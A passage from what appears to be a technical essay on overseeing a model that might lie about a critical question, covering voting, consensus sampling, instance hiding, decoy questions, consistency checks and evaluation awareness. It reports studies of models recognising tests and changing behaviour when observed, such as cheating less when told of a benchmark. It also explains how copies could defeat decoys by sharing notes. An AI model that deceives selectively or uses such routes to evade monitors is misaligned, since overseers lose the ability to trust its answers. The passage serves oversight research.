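independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, 100 votes count as 100/50.5, or about two. However many votes there are, they never count as more than 1/ρ.

When all the votes come from one model, ρ measures how unevenly the errors are spread over questions. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) gives ρ as the variance of the failure probability across questions, divided by ε(1 − ε). For the first model above, ρ is 0, and for the second it is 1.

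The effective number of votes measures how much the share of wrong votes fluctuates, not whether the majority is right. As the number of votes grows, the result for each question converges to the model's most common answer, so the accuracy of voting converges to the share of questions on which that answer is right. All four models in this table have a 10% error rate on yes-or-no questions.

| Where the model fails | ρ | Most independent votes it can be worth | Error rate with very many votes |
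|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time on every question | 0 | No limit | 0% |
| 40% of the time on a quarter of questions | 0.33 | 3 | 0% |
| 60% of the time on a sixth of questions | 0.56 | 1.8 | 16.7% |
| Always, on a tenth of questions | 1 | 1 | 10% |

Voting makes the third model worse because it turns a 60% chance of failure on some questions into near certainty. Fortuna and Bertalanič prove that on yes-or-no questions, voting can raise or lower accuracy by at most 2ε(1 − ε)(1 − ρ). At ε = 10% and ρ = 0.78, this limit is just under four percentage points.

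When a question has more than two possible answers, the right answer can win with only 40% of the votes if the wrong votes are scattered, but often they aren't. *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) finds that when the majority of 20 samples from one model is wrong, the wrong answers are more concentrated on a single option than they would be by chance. In the extreme case, which *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a self-consistent error, 15 random samples all repeat the model's wrong answer.

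A better rule than counting votes doesn't remove the problem either. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, study yes-or-no questions on which each model errs when a hidden score falls below a threshold. Part of the score is common to all the models, such as the difficulty of the question, and the rest is specific to each one. Even the best possible rule for combining infinitely many models then has an error rate of

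Φ(Φ⁻¹(ε) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If each model errs 10% of the time and the hidden scores have a correlation of 0.5, the floor is 3.5%. This ρ is the correlation between hidden scores, and the correlation between the errors themselves is lower.

### Rewording the same question

The most direct test of voting over wordings comes from Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*. They took questions from four benchmarks and had a language model reword each of them several times, on average about eight times for one of the benchmarks. Automatic filters removed rewordings that changed the meaning, and human annotators agreed with the filters on 92–98% of the pairs they checked. Thirteen models then answered every version with random sampling turned off, so any difference between answers came from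 the wording. The results for GPT-4.1 are typical of the stronger models:

| Benchmark | Original wording | Average over wordings | Majority over wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.3% | 37.4% | 38.4% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 76.3% | 73.7% | 75.1% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 89.7% | 93.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 94.4% | 90.5% | 90.9% |

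Taking the majority answer removes 38% of the average wording's failures on GSM8K but less than 2% on SimpleQA. A likely explanation is that calculation errors vary with the wording, while rewording a question doesn't supply a fact the model has never learned. On the other two benchmarks, the majority removes 4–5% of failures.

The majority vote hardly improves on the original wording. Out of 1,040 SimpleQA questions, it corrected about 46 of GPT-4.1's failures and made about 45 of its right answers wrong. Across the four benchmarks, it corrected between 7% and 22% of the questions the model had failed in the original wording.

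These figures probably understate what voting can do. On the two factual benchmarks, Faghih and colleagues took the majority over grades (correct, incorrect or not attempted) instead of over the answers themselves, so different wrong answers were counted together. Failures also included refusals to guess, which occurred on 12% of the original SimpleQA questions, and the original wordings may have had an advantage if they appeared in training data. Still, if most errors had depended on the wording, the majority would have beaten the average by far more than one point on SimpleQA. Models often gave the right answer in at least one wording, in some cases for an extra 30% of questions, but that answer didn't win the vote.

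Newer models seem to gain little from voting across different orders of the answer options. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) combines a model's votes on eight versions of a multiple-choice question, with the options in different orders. This raised accuracy by 5.63 points for GLM-5.3-Flash but only 0.46 for GPT-6.1-sol. Reordering the options is a smaller change than rewording the question, so this is weaker evidence about paraphrases.

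Lies and flattery may behave differently from gaps in knowledge. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models misuse what they remember about a user, includes a measure of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On a subset of 50 samples, Gemini 3 Pro's sycophancy failure rate was 100% both before and after the samples were paraphrased, and GPT-5.2's was 52% both times. Gemini 3 Pro must have failed on the same samples in both versions, since it failed on all of them, but GPT-5.2 could in principle have failed on different ones.

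### Sampling the same wording again

Extra votes can add little when they all come from the same wording. Fortuna and Bertalanič had 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters answer questions from five benchmarks, with up to 30 samples per question. The average correlation between samples was 0.78, and they calculated that 30 votes were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.53 independent ones, depending on the model. Going from two votes to 30 raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, but the share of questions that at least one of the 30 samples got right was 5 to 20 points higher than the accuracy of a single sample.

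Most of these models had to state an answer before explaining it, which probably made their errors more persistent. Two models reasoned first anyway, and taking the majority of 30 votes raised their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points. A chain of reasoning can go wrong in a different place each time, so more of its errors cancel out. For one model, making the sampling more random lowered the correlation but didn't change the accuracy of the vote, because the added variety consisted of other wrong answers.

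Voting also makes answers look more reliable than they are. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) uses language models to label texts for social science and takes the majority over differently worded prompts. With ten wordings, the agreement between labels reaches 0.95, but the paper cautions that a systematic bias would survive the vote. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) has models check mathematical solutions step by step. One of GPT-OSS 20B's scores on altered problems fell from 76.3% to 32.0% with majority voting, which the paper attributes to a wrong heuristic that the model applies consistently. But by the bound above, voting can lower an accuracy of 76.3% by at most 36 points, so part of the 44-point fall probably has another cause, such as different sampling settings.

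### Errors that different models share

If one model repeats its own mistakes, an overseer could ask several models instead. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. It used 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. On Helm, pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

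Models from the same company shared more errors, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This is a bad sign for oversight because an overseer would want to combine the best models available.

Some of the errors that models share may be mistakes in the answer key, which would make every good model appear to fail in the same way. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a clear case of this in questions that ask for order-of-magnitude estimates. When they removed questions with implausible reference answers, the average correlation between different models' biases fell from 0.63 to 0.41, which is still substantial.

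In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

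Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. The 15 models have an average accuracy of about 75%, so the vote removed more than a third of the average model's errors, and it beat 11 of the 15 models. An overseer who doesn't know which model is best would gain from voting. But finding the best model takes only a set of questions with known answers, and after that, including the other 14 models in a vote lowers accuracy.

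Mixtures chosen for their quality can also score below their best member. Fortuna and Bertalanič searched for the best team of five models, and the team they selected most often had a correlation of 0.37, well below a typical model's correlation with itself. It scored 83.2%, 22 points above the average of its members but below the strongest member's 86.8%. On order-of-magnitude estimates, a team of five smaller models did beat its best member, because one model's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate.

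Correlated errors also affect the AI judges that score answers during training. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tests nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another, and finds that they are worth 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges are worth 3.51 independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 by the formula above, so even a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence than it seems. Using different model families or prompt styles did not eliminate the shared errors.

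An overseer can compare the reasoning behind several answers instead of only counting votes. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) arrange the models' reasoning in a tree that branches where lines of argument diverge. Another model, the auditor, compares the steps just after each branching point and chooses between them. When the majority is wrong but a minority is right, a majority vote fails by definition. The auditor chose the right answer in 65% of these cases on GSM8K and 82% on a set of competition problems. The models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. The method also needs at least one correct line of reasoning to choose from, so it can't help when a model gives the same false answer in every wording.

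### Reliability amplification

Reliability amplification is a 2016 proposal for making an AI agent less likely to behave badly. It was meant to complement methods that build a capable agent from many calls to a weaker one. Each extra call is another chance to fail. If each call goes wrong 1% of the time, a process that needs ten good calls fails almost 10% of the time.

The proposal models each copy of the agent as adversarial with probability ε and well-intentioned otherwise. The overseer samples three copies, lets them discuss the problem, and has each propose an action. Each copy then votes for every proposal it approves of, and the overseer picks at random among the proposals with the most approvals. The probability that two or more copies are adversarial is about 3ε², or about 0.03% when ε = 1%.

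The remaining difficulty is when exactly one of the three copies is adversarial, which happens about 3% of the time. The two good copies then have to recognise each other's proposals as good. Suppose a problem has 99 good answers and one bad one, and the agent picks one at random. If the good copies can't agree on one of the 99, the vote may not separate the bad answer from the others, and the failure rate stays at 1%. An adversarial copy that is much more capable than the other two could also steer the discussion towards failures they can't detect.

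The reduction from ε to about 3ε² also requires that failures don't depend on the input. Taking the majority makes failure more likely on questions where the agent fails more than half the time. If it fails 60% of the time on a particular question, a simple majority of 11 copies fails 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 fails 98%.

The scheme might instead target failures that have nothing to do with the question, such as an agent becoming incorrigible (resisting correction) because of a flaw in its motives. But it is unclear why such a flaw would appear at random in only some copies of the same model. And an overseer who fears a lie about one particular question is worried about a failure that does depend on the input.

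### Abstaining when models disagree

A vote always produces an answer, even when there is little agreement. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) propose a method that can decline to answer. The overseer has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe on the given question, without knowing which ones. The method also needs the probability each model assigns to any proposed answer, and language models can calculate this.

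In each round, the algorithm picks a model at random and samples an answer from it. It then computes the probability of that answer under all k models and accepts it with probability

(average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

If it accepts nothing in R rounds, it abstains.

Suppose three models answer the ibuprofen question, and s is 2. Two honest models each answer "safe" with probability one in a million, and a compromised model always answers "safe". In each round, the algorithm draws "not safe" two thirds of the time and accepts it with probability 3/4, so it has a 1/2 chance of outputting that answer. It draws "safe" a third of the time but accepts it with a probability of only three in a million. With up to ten rounds, it abstains about 0.1% of the time and outputs "safe" about twice in a million runs.

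In general, the probability of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. Multiplying the chance of drawing an answer by the chance of accepting it cancels the average over all k models and leaves the average of the s smallest probabilities. This can't exceed the average over the s safest models, and a union bound over the rounds gives the factor R.

On a yes-or-no question like this one, a simple majority of the three models would work just as well. Consensus sampling is better for long outputs such as programs, where two models almost never write exactly the same text, so there is no majority to count. A program with a hidden vulnerability may look harmless to every inspector, but it is far more probable under the model that inserted the vulnerability than under the others.

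The bound holds for every question without assuming independent errors, but it depends on the safe models' risk on that question. If they share a misconception, the algorithm will probably output it. In the talk *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai (2025) gives the example of models with a 5% chance of being jailbroken, or tricked into ignoring their safety training. Multiplying that risk by ten makes the guarantee almost worthless. The method suits harms that a well-behaved model would almost never cause, such as planted vulnerabilities and backdoors. With three models and s = 2, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in two of them.

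The algorithm's drawback is that it sometimes abstains. The overlap of two distributions is the sum, over all possible answers, of the smaller of the two probabilities. If the two safe models among three have an overlap of 0.2, the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9^R after R rounds, so 44 rounds are enough to bring this below 1%. However, more rounds also raise the bound on the risk. For long texts, the overlap between two good models may be so small that the algorithm almost always abstains, which Kalai and colleagues call a crucial limitation.

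Their experiment avoided this difficulty. For 30 prompts, two of the three sources drew ordinary samples from the same image model, and the third hid a credit card number in its images. Picking a source at random would return a tampered image a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one, and its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of tampered images could be as high as 12%. The attacker was also simple and gave zero probability to every image except its own.

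An overseer with a single model could run the same algorithm on the model's answers to several wordings of a question, since the algorithm needs only a set of distributions. The guarantee would then require that at least s of the wordings almost never produce the lie, and the bound on abstention requires s to be more than half the number of wordings. A model that lies about ibuprofen in every wording would meet neither condition. Its answers would overlap almost completely, so the algorithm would output the lie without abstaining.

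## Can an AI tell which of many queries is the one that matters?

Every wording of the ibuprofen question reveals what the overseer wants to know, so a model that intends to lie about it can lie every time. If the overseer could get the answer without revealing the question, the model couldn't single out that question to lie about.

Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian studied this problem in *On Hiding Information from an Oracle*. One player wants to know f(x) but can't compute it, and the other can compute f for any input. The first player disguises x as another input y, asks for f(y), and works out f(x) from the reply. The second player can't infer x from y. Beaver (1990), in *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems*, explains that the three researchers had in mind a smart card that borrows computing power from a shared machine while keeping its user's data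 private.

Strict instance hiding requires that the messages an oracle receives have the same distribution for every input x of a given length. The messages therefore reveal nothing about x except its length, even to an oracle with unlimited computing power.

### Hiding with a random self-reduction

The reduction for discrete logarithms hides most of its input from the oracle. To find the logarithm of 9 modulo 11, the corrector requested the logarithm of 8, a query that any other nonzero number was equally likely to produce. But the query also reveals the prime 11 and the base 2. Beaver removes this leak by making both depend only on the length of x. For inputs of n bits, the prime is the smallest one above 2^n, and the base is the smallest number whose powers include every nonzero value modulo that prime.

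The linear corrector makes two queries, 70 and 50. Neither reveals the input alone, but an oracle that sees both can subtract them to get the input, 20. To hide the input, an overseer would have to send the queries to separate oracles that can't communicate.

### What a single oracle can't be kept from learning

Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian proved that nobody can hide the inputs of an NP-hard function (one at least as hard to compute as any problem in NP) from a single oracle, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. The logarithm example shows the idea of the proof. Suppose we have recorded the query 8 and its answer, 3. The query has the same distribution for every x, so for any x there is a random exponent that would have produced it. For x = 9 the exponent is 7, which gives the logarithm 3 − 7 = −4, or 6 modulo 10, and 2⁶ is indeed 9 modulo 11. For x = 5 the exponent is 9, which gives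 3 − 9 = −6, or 4 modulo 10, and 2⁴ is 5 modulo 11. With this one recorded pair, the right exponent is therefore a short proof of the logarithm of any x.

Suppose an NP-hard yes-or-no function had a hiding scheme. Given one recorded conversation for each input length, both its "yes" and "no" answers would have short proofs of this kind, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse as in Feigenbaum and Fortnow's theorem. Most functions can't have a single-oracle scheme even if the hierarchy does collapse. Beaver shows that any function with such a scheme has a description of polynomial length, but a typical yes-or-no function of n bits takes about 2^n bits to describe.

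The proof works only if the hiding is perfect. If the distribution of queries varies even slightly with x, a recorded conversation may not work for every x. Mu and Vasudevan (2024), in *Instance-Hiding Interactive Proofs*, extend the result to imperfect hiding for schemes in which the oracle also proves its answer. They replace the single record with many, and estimate for each one what share of the matching random choices lead to "yes". They conclude that a scheme that leaks a negligible amount can't handle NP-hard problems either, unless the hierarchy collapses. They also prove that if any problem that is hard on average has such a scheme, then one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most of cryptography depends on them.

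### Several oracles that can't communicate

The limit disappears with enough oracles. Beaver and Feigenbaum proved that every function on n-bit inputs has an instance-hiding scheme if the querier can consult n + 1 oracles that cannot communicate with each other during the process.

The construction combines the polynomial method with secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces that are each random on their own. Suppose the input is the two bits 1 and 0, and f is "a or b", which equals a + b − ab. The querier works modulo 5 and picks a random number for each bit, say 3 and 2. Oracle number t receives 1 + 3t and 0 + 2t in place of the two bits and evaluates the polynomial on them.

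| Oracle | Numbers received | Value of a + b − ab modulo 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 and 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 and 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 and 1 | 1 |

The three values lie on a polynomial in t of degree at most 2, whose value at t = 0 is the answer. The querier interpolates as before and gets 3·3 − 3·3 + 1 = 1, so "1 or 0" is true. Each oracle receives one of 25 pairs of numbers, all equally likely whatever the two bits are. With n bits, the polynomial has degree at most n, so the method takes n + 1 oracles.

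A question of 125 characters, or about 1,000 bits, would therefore take 1,001 oracles. Fortnow and Szegedy report in *On the Power of Two-Local Random Reductions* that later work reduced the number to n/(c log n) for any constant c. With c = 1 and logarithms to base 2, that is about 100 oracles for 1,000 bits. Fortnow and Szegedy also prove that two oracles with one-bit answers are too few for NP-hard problems if the querier sends both questions at once, again unless the hierarchy collapses.

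The oracles in this construction may agree on anything beforehand. *Encrypted Queries to Multiple Oracles* (1990) also considers oracles that can't coordinate even in advance, in which case two are enough for any function. Each of those two oracles holds random data that the other doesn't know. Copies of one AI model have the same weights, so the version that allows prior agreement fits them better.

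An oracle can still give a false answer when the input is hidden from it. If the third oracle had returned 0 instead of 1, the querier would have wrongly concluded that "1 or 0" is false, even though the oracle couldn't have known its lie would have that effect. The querier could correct a limited number of errors by consulting extra oracles, as with any polynomial.

An instance-hiding proof also protects against oracles that all lie. *Hiding Instances in Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems* (Beaver, Feigenbaum and Shoup, 1991) uses 2(n + 1) provers for an n-bit input, or 2,002 for 1,000 bits, arranged in pairs. Both members of a pair receive the same random-looking query. One states the value of the polynomial, and the verifier then questions the two separately until they have proved it. The method covers exactly the yes-or-no functions whose answers both have proofs that a computer can check in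 exponential time. Feigenbaum and Ostrovsky found that one prover is enough only if the function already has a single-oracle hiding scheme and is computable with polynomial memory.

### What encryption would change

All these results concern oracles with unlimited computing power. Fully homomorphic encryption, which Craig Gentry first constructed in 2009, instead assumes that the oracle cannot break the encryption. The user encrypts x, a server calculates with the encrypted data without decrypting it, and the user decrypts the result to get f(x). This works in principle for any function that the server can compute, including NP-hard ones, so it avoids the limit set by the theorem of Abadi, Feigenbaum and Kilian. Its main drawback is that calculating with encrypted data is typically slower by several orders of magnitude, which is a severe problem for a large language model.

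A more basic problem for oversight is that homomorphic encryption hides the question from whoever runs the server but doesn't change what the model computes. The server runs the model's usual calculation in encrypted form, and the result decrypts to A(x), the answer the model would have given to the plain question. If the model lies about ibuprofen, the decrypted answer is the same lie. A random self-reduction is useful because it gives the model different questions.

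Encryption could play a similar role if the model received the encrypted text as input and computed f on it without decrypting it. But the model would need an explicit program for f, which nobody has for drug safety. The overseer would also need a way to check the result, and Mu and Vasudevan say it is an open problem what instance-hiding proofs can achieve when the hiding relies on the prover's limited computing power.

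### Copies of a model as separate oracles

An overseer can come close to Beaver and Feigenbaum's setting by running many copies of a model, each in a fresh context and without access to the others' conversations. Since the copies share their weights, the overseer has to assume that they follow a common strategy. But if each query is truly random, it has the same distribution whether x is critical or trivial. A copy's answer depends only on its weights, its own random choices and the query, so even with a common strategy, each copy is equally likely to answer falsely in both cases. The strategy can raise the error rate on random queries, but the overseer can measure that rate.

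The protection ends once copies can compare queries, for example through notes that persist between sessions, a shared file system, or a searchable log of earlier conversations. An overseer who puts several queries into one prompt also lets a single copy compare them. The random numbers must be unpredictable, because a model that could predict r could recover x from x + r alone.

Separating the copies isn't enough for questions in ordinary language, because a question such as one about warfarin and ibuprofen is recognisable on its own and has no known random self-reduction.

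### Hiding a question among decoys

The overseer can still make it harder for the model to know which of its answers matters. Suppose the overseer mixes one real question with N decoys from the training distribution D, and the model knows that exactly one is real. Let R(q) be the probability, as far as the model can tell, that an overseer with a real question would ask q. The model can then give each question the weight

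w(q) = R(q) / D(q),

which is how many times likelier the question is to appear as the real one than as a decoy. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a particular question is the real one is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

If the real question has a weight of 1,000 and each of 99 decoys has a weight of 1, the model's probability that it has found the real question is 1000/1099, or about 91%, so the decoys barely hide it. The result is the same if each question goes to a separate copy that knows one question in 100 is real.

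| Weight of the real question | Model's probability with 99 decoys | Decoys that lower it to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99 |
| 10 | 9% | 990 |
| 100 | 50% | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 99,000 |

Three independent clues are enough to give a weight of 1,000, without any obvious giveaway, if each is ten times as common in real questions as in decoys. The clues could be an unusual topic, a more careful prompt and access to a patient's actual records.

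The overseer can bring the probability down to 1% either by adding decoys or by making them more similar to the real question. Bogdanov and Trevisan's verifier adds decoys to hide a reduction's queries. This always works if the weight is known and finite, but here it takes 99,000 decoys for every real question. Only 99 are needed if their topics, wording, length, attached files and available tools follow the same distribution as those of real questions. For the ibuprofen question, the decoys could ask the same thing about earlier patients on warfarin, with their records attached.

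It helps if the overseer already knows how those earlier cases turned out. Suppose the model lies about exactly one of the 100 questions. If it can't tell them apart, it lies about the real question 1% of the time and about a decoy 99% of the time, where the overseer can catch it. With the poorly matched decoys, a model that lies about the question most likely to be real always lies about the real one, because that question has the greatest weight. Matched decoys also expose a model that lies about every patient on warfarin, whether the case is real or a decoy.

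If the decoys match the real questions so well that the model can't tell them apart, its error rate on decoys is, on average, its error rate on real questions of that kind. This is much more informative than an error rate over all of D, but the model may still be wrong about this particular patient, for instance because of a rare condition that few of the decoys share. Some important questions also have no earlier cases. An overseer who asks whether it is safe to release an AI system with unprecedented abilities can't easily find 99 similar questions with known answers.

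### How well models distinguish tests from real use

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, gives an idea of how hard it is to make good decoys. Developers try to make tests look like real use, and a model that can still tell the two apart could probably also pick out a real question among artificial ones.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. After each transcript, they asked the model up to five questions about where the transcript came from, and scored the transcript by the share of answers that pointed to a test. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

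The scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. On a 2025 benchmark that Li and colleagues build on, scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of AI agents at work.

In the decoy problem, if the scores of real and decoy transcripts follow bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUROC of 0.89 would pick the one real transcript out of 100 about 24% of the time. A model with an AUROC of 0.76 would succeed about 8% of the time, compared with 1% by guessing. Both models fall short of the 91% in the example, but they do much better than chance.

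Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat their figures as an upper limit on what models notice spontaneously. But this assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested, and a deceptive model would have a reason to hide its ability. The real transcripts came from public sources, so they may also differ from any company's traffic.

Tests that match real use more closely are much harder to detect. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) summarised the tasks from UK AISI's own sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and recreated them in simulations. Another model played the user and produced the results of the agent's commands. The tested models were then shown a real and a simulated transcript and asked which was the test. Most did worse than chance. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was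 right 62% of the time, which by the same conversion means finding one real transcript among 100 about 3% of the time.

The models did much better when the simulated tasks gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Their explanations often mentioned sensitive situations and high stakes. Souly and colleagues therefore distinguish suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment, which their simulation mostly removed, from suspicion caused by the task itself. The second kind may be unavoidable if models rarely meet such tasks in real use. In the decoy problem, this corresponds to an important question that has a high weight however carefully the overseer words it.

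Other developers have also had some success with realistic simulations. According to OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models judge its simulated conversations to be tests about as often as they do real traffic, unlike traditional evaluations. But simulations that reuse real conversations can retain traces of the model that took part in them. Li and colleagues found such traces even after having models rewrite up to the last nine messages. The original model's identity accounted for about 11% of the variation in how test-like real conversations appeared.

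### Unspoken awareness and its effects

Developers often measure awareness by counting how frequently a model mentions that it may be in a test. In the sabotage scenarios of Souly and colleagues, the early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before answering, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds that Beam mentions tests about as often in safety evaluations as in ordinary use, except in a jailbreak evaluation. The report cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that a linear classifier can use a model's internal activations to distinguish tests from real use in every model it examines, regardless of size. An overseer who reads only the transcripts could therefore overestimate how well the decoys work.

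Recognition matters most if it changes what a model does. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses audits in which an investigator examined a model's internal states. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the investigator linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether these choices made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

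In an informal experiment, peralice (2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*) gave Claude Fable 5.2 and Fable 5.1 a task that they could complete by cheating. When the prompt said that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This comparison covers only one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

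*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect from models that behave well only under observation. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct objective improved its results considerably, and telling it an incorrect one worsened them. This may also explain the drop for Fable 5.2, since the added sentence mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour. If so, an overseer who uses decoys has to conceal the purpose of the questions as well as which one is real.

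## Can consistency checks expose a single lie?

An overseer who can't hide the important question can look for signs of a lie in the model's other answers. Suppose a model claims that ibuprofen is safe for the patient on warfarin, but truthfully answers that warfarin slows clotting and that ibuprofen can make the stomach bleed. The last two answers cast doubt on the first, and an overseer who asks all three questions may notice.

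### The linearity test

The best-understood check of this kind is Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's linearity test. Take a program A that receives a string of bits and returns a single bit. To add two strings, add them bit by bit modulo 2, so that 1100 + 1010 = 0110. The tester picks two random strings x and y, queries the program on x, y and x + y, and checks whether

A(x) + A(y) = A(x + y).

A linear function always passes. The converse is less obvious: a program that usually passes must be close to a linear function. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, state it as follows:

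if Pr[A passes] ≥ 1 − η, then some linear function agrees with A on at least a fraction 1 − η of inputs.

To prove this, for each linear function L, let c be the share of inputs on which A agrees with L, minus the share on which it disagrees. The test passes with probability ½ + ½ × (the sum of the cubes of these numbers). Since their squares add up to 1, the sum of their cubes can't exceed the largest c. The test therefore passes with probability at most ½ + ½ × (the largest c), which is the share of inputs on which A agrees with the nearest linear function.

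If a program differs from every linear function on at least 1% of inputs, each test fails with probability at least 1%, and the chance that 300 tests all pass is less than 5%. The number of tests needed is proportional to 1/η (*On Optimal Testing of Linearity*, 2024). It doesn't depend on the length of the strings (*High Dimensional Expanders and Property Testing*, 2013), so 300 tests work as well for a million bits as for ten. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) uses the test as a first step in checking long proofs. The verifier rejects any alleged proof that is far from linear, so later steps only have to examine which linear function the proof encodes.

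Random tests, however, rarely find a single lie. If a program is wrong on just one of the 1,024 ten-bit strings, a test can fail only when that string is among its three queries, which happens about 0.3% of the time. The overseer does much better by including the important question x in every test. If A(x) is the one wrong answer, the check A(x) + A(r) = A(x + r) fails for 1,022 of the 1,024 possible values of r. More generally, if A agrees with a linear function on all but a fraction ε of inputs, a wrong A(x) fails this check with probability at least 1 − 2ε, by the same union bound as for the linear corrector.

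### Questioning provers separately

The linearity test assumes that the answer to each query doesn't depend on the other queries. Someone who sees x, y and x + y together can easily invent three answers that add up. Detectives question suspects in separate rooms to prevent this, and complexity theorists separate the provers in multi-prover interactive proofs for the same reason.

Suppose a verifier sends all three strings to one prover, Carol, and only one of them, picked at random, to another prover, Dave, who can't communicate with her. Dave can't tell which other strings Carol received, so his answers form a fixed table with one entry per string. If the entries for the three strings don't add up, then either Carol's answers don't add up and fail the test, or they differ from Dave's on at least one string, which the verifier has at least a one in three chance of having sent him.

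A verifier with one prover can check any problem in PSPACE. Using two separated provers lets it check any problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time.

### A random walk away from the question

Questions in ordinary language also have consistency constraints, though few are equations. For example, "Is Anna older than Ben?" and "Is Ben younger than Anna?" must have the same answer. These constraints form a graph in which each question is a point and an edge joins two questions if their true answers must satisfy some constraint. A check is exact if it passes when both answers are true and fails when exactly one is false. If both are false, it may pass.

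A lie about x then fails the check on every edge between x and a question the model answered truthfully. The model can prevent this only by also lying about all the neighbours of x, then their neighbours, and so on. If edges connect all the questions, directly or indirectly, a model that passes every check must be lying about all of them or none.

Nobody can check every edge, but checking the few along a random walk may be enough. The following argument is not from a published source, although each step is elementary. The overseer starts at x and takes k steps, each along a random edge to a neighbouring question. A separate copy of the model answers each question on the path, and the overseer checks each pair of neighbouring answers. Let γ measure how far the endpoint's distribution is from D, so that the endpoint's probability of falling in any given set of questions is at most γ higher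 than that of a random question from D. The model then answers the endpoint falsely with probability at most ε + γ.

Suppose the answer to x is a lie and the answer to the endpoint is true. Somewhere along the path, a false answer must come directly before a true one, and the check between them fails. For every x about which the model lies,

Pr[every check passes] ≤ Pr[the endpoint's answer is false] ≤ ε + γ.

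This guarantees that the overseer will detect a lie on any single question, though a failed check doesn't reveal which answer is false. Only the endpoint has to look like a draw from D, so the questions near x can be as rare as x, and the model may answer all of them falsely.

Suppose each question in D describes a patient by ten independent yes-or-no details, such as whether the patient is over 65 or has kidney disease. Each step of the walk redraws one randomly chosen detail from its distribution in D. Once all ten have been redrawn, the patient is an ordinary draw from D. The probability that 50 steps miss at least one detail is at most 10 × 0.9⁵⁰, or 5.2%. With an error rate of 0.1%, a lie about any patient therefore passes all the checks at most 5.3% of the time, and two independent walks reduce this to 0.3%.

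The argument assumes that the checks are exact, that the walk mixes (its endpoint is distributed like D), and that the model's answer to each question is fixed in advance. A model that saw the whole path could lie about every question on it. Putting each question to a separate copy of the model prevents this, provided the copies can't recognise a test from a single question.

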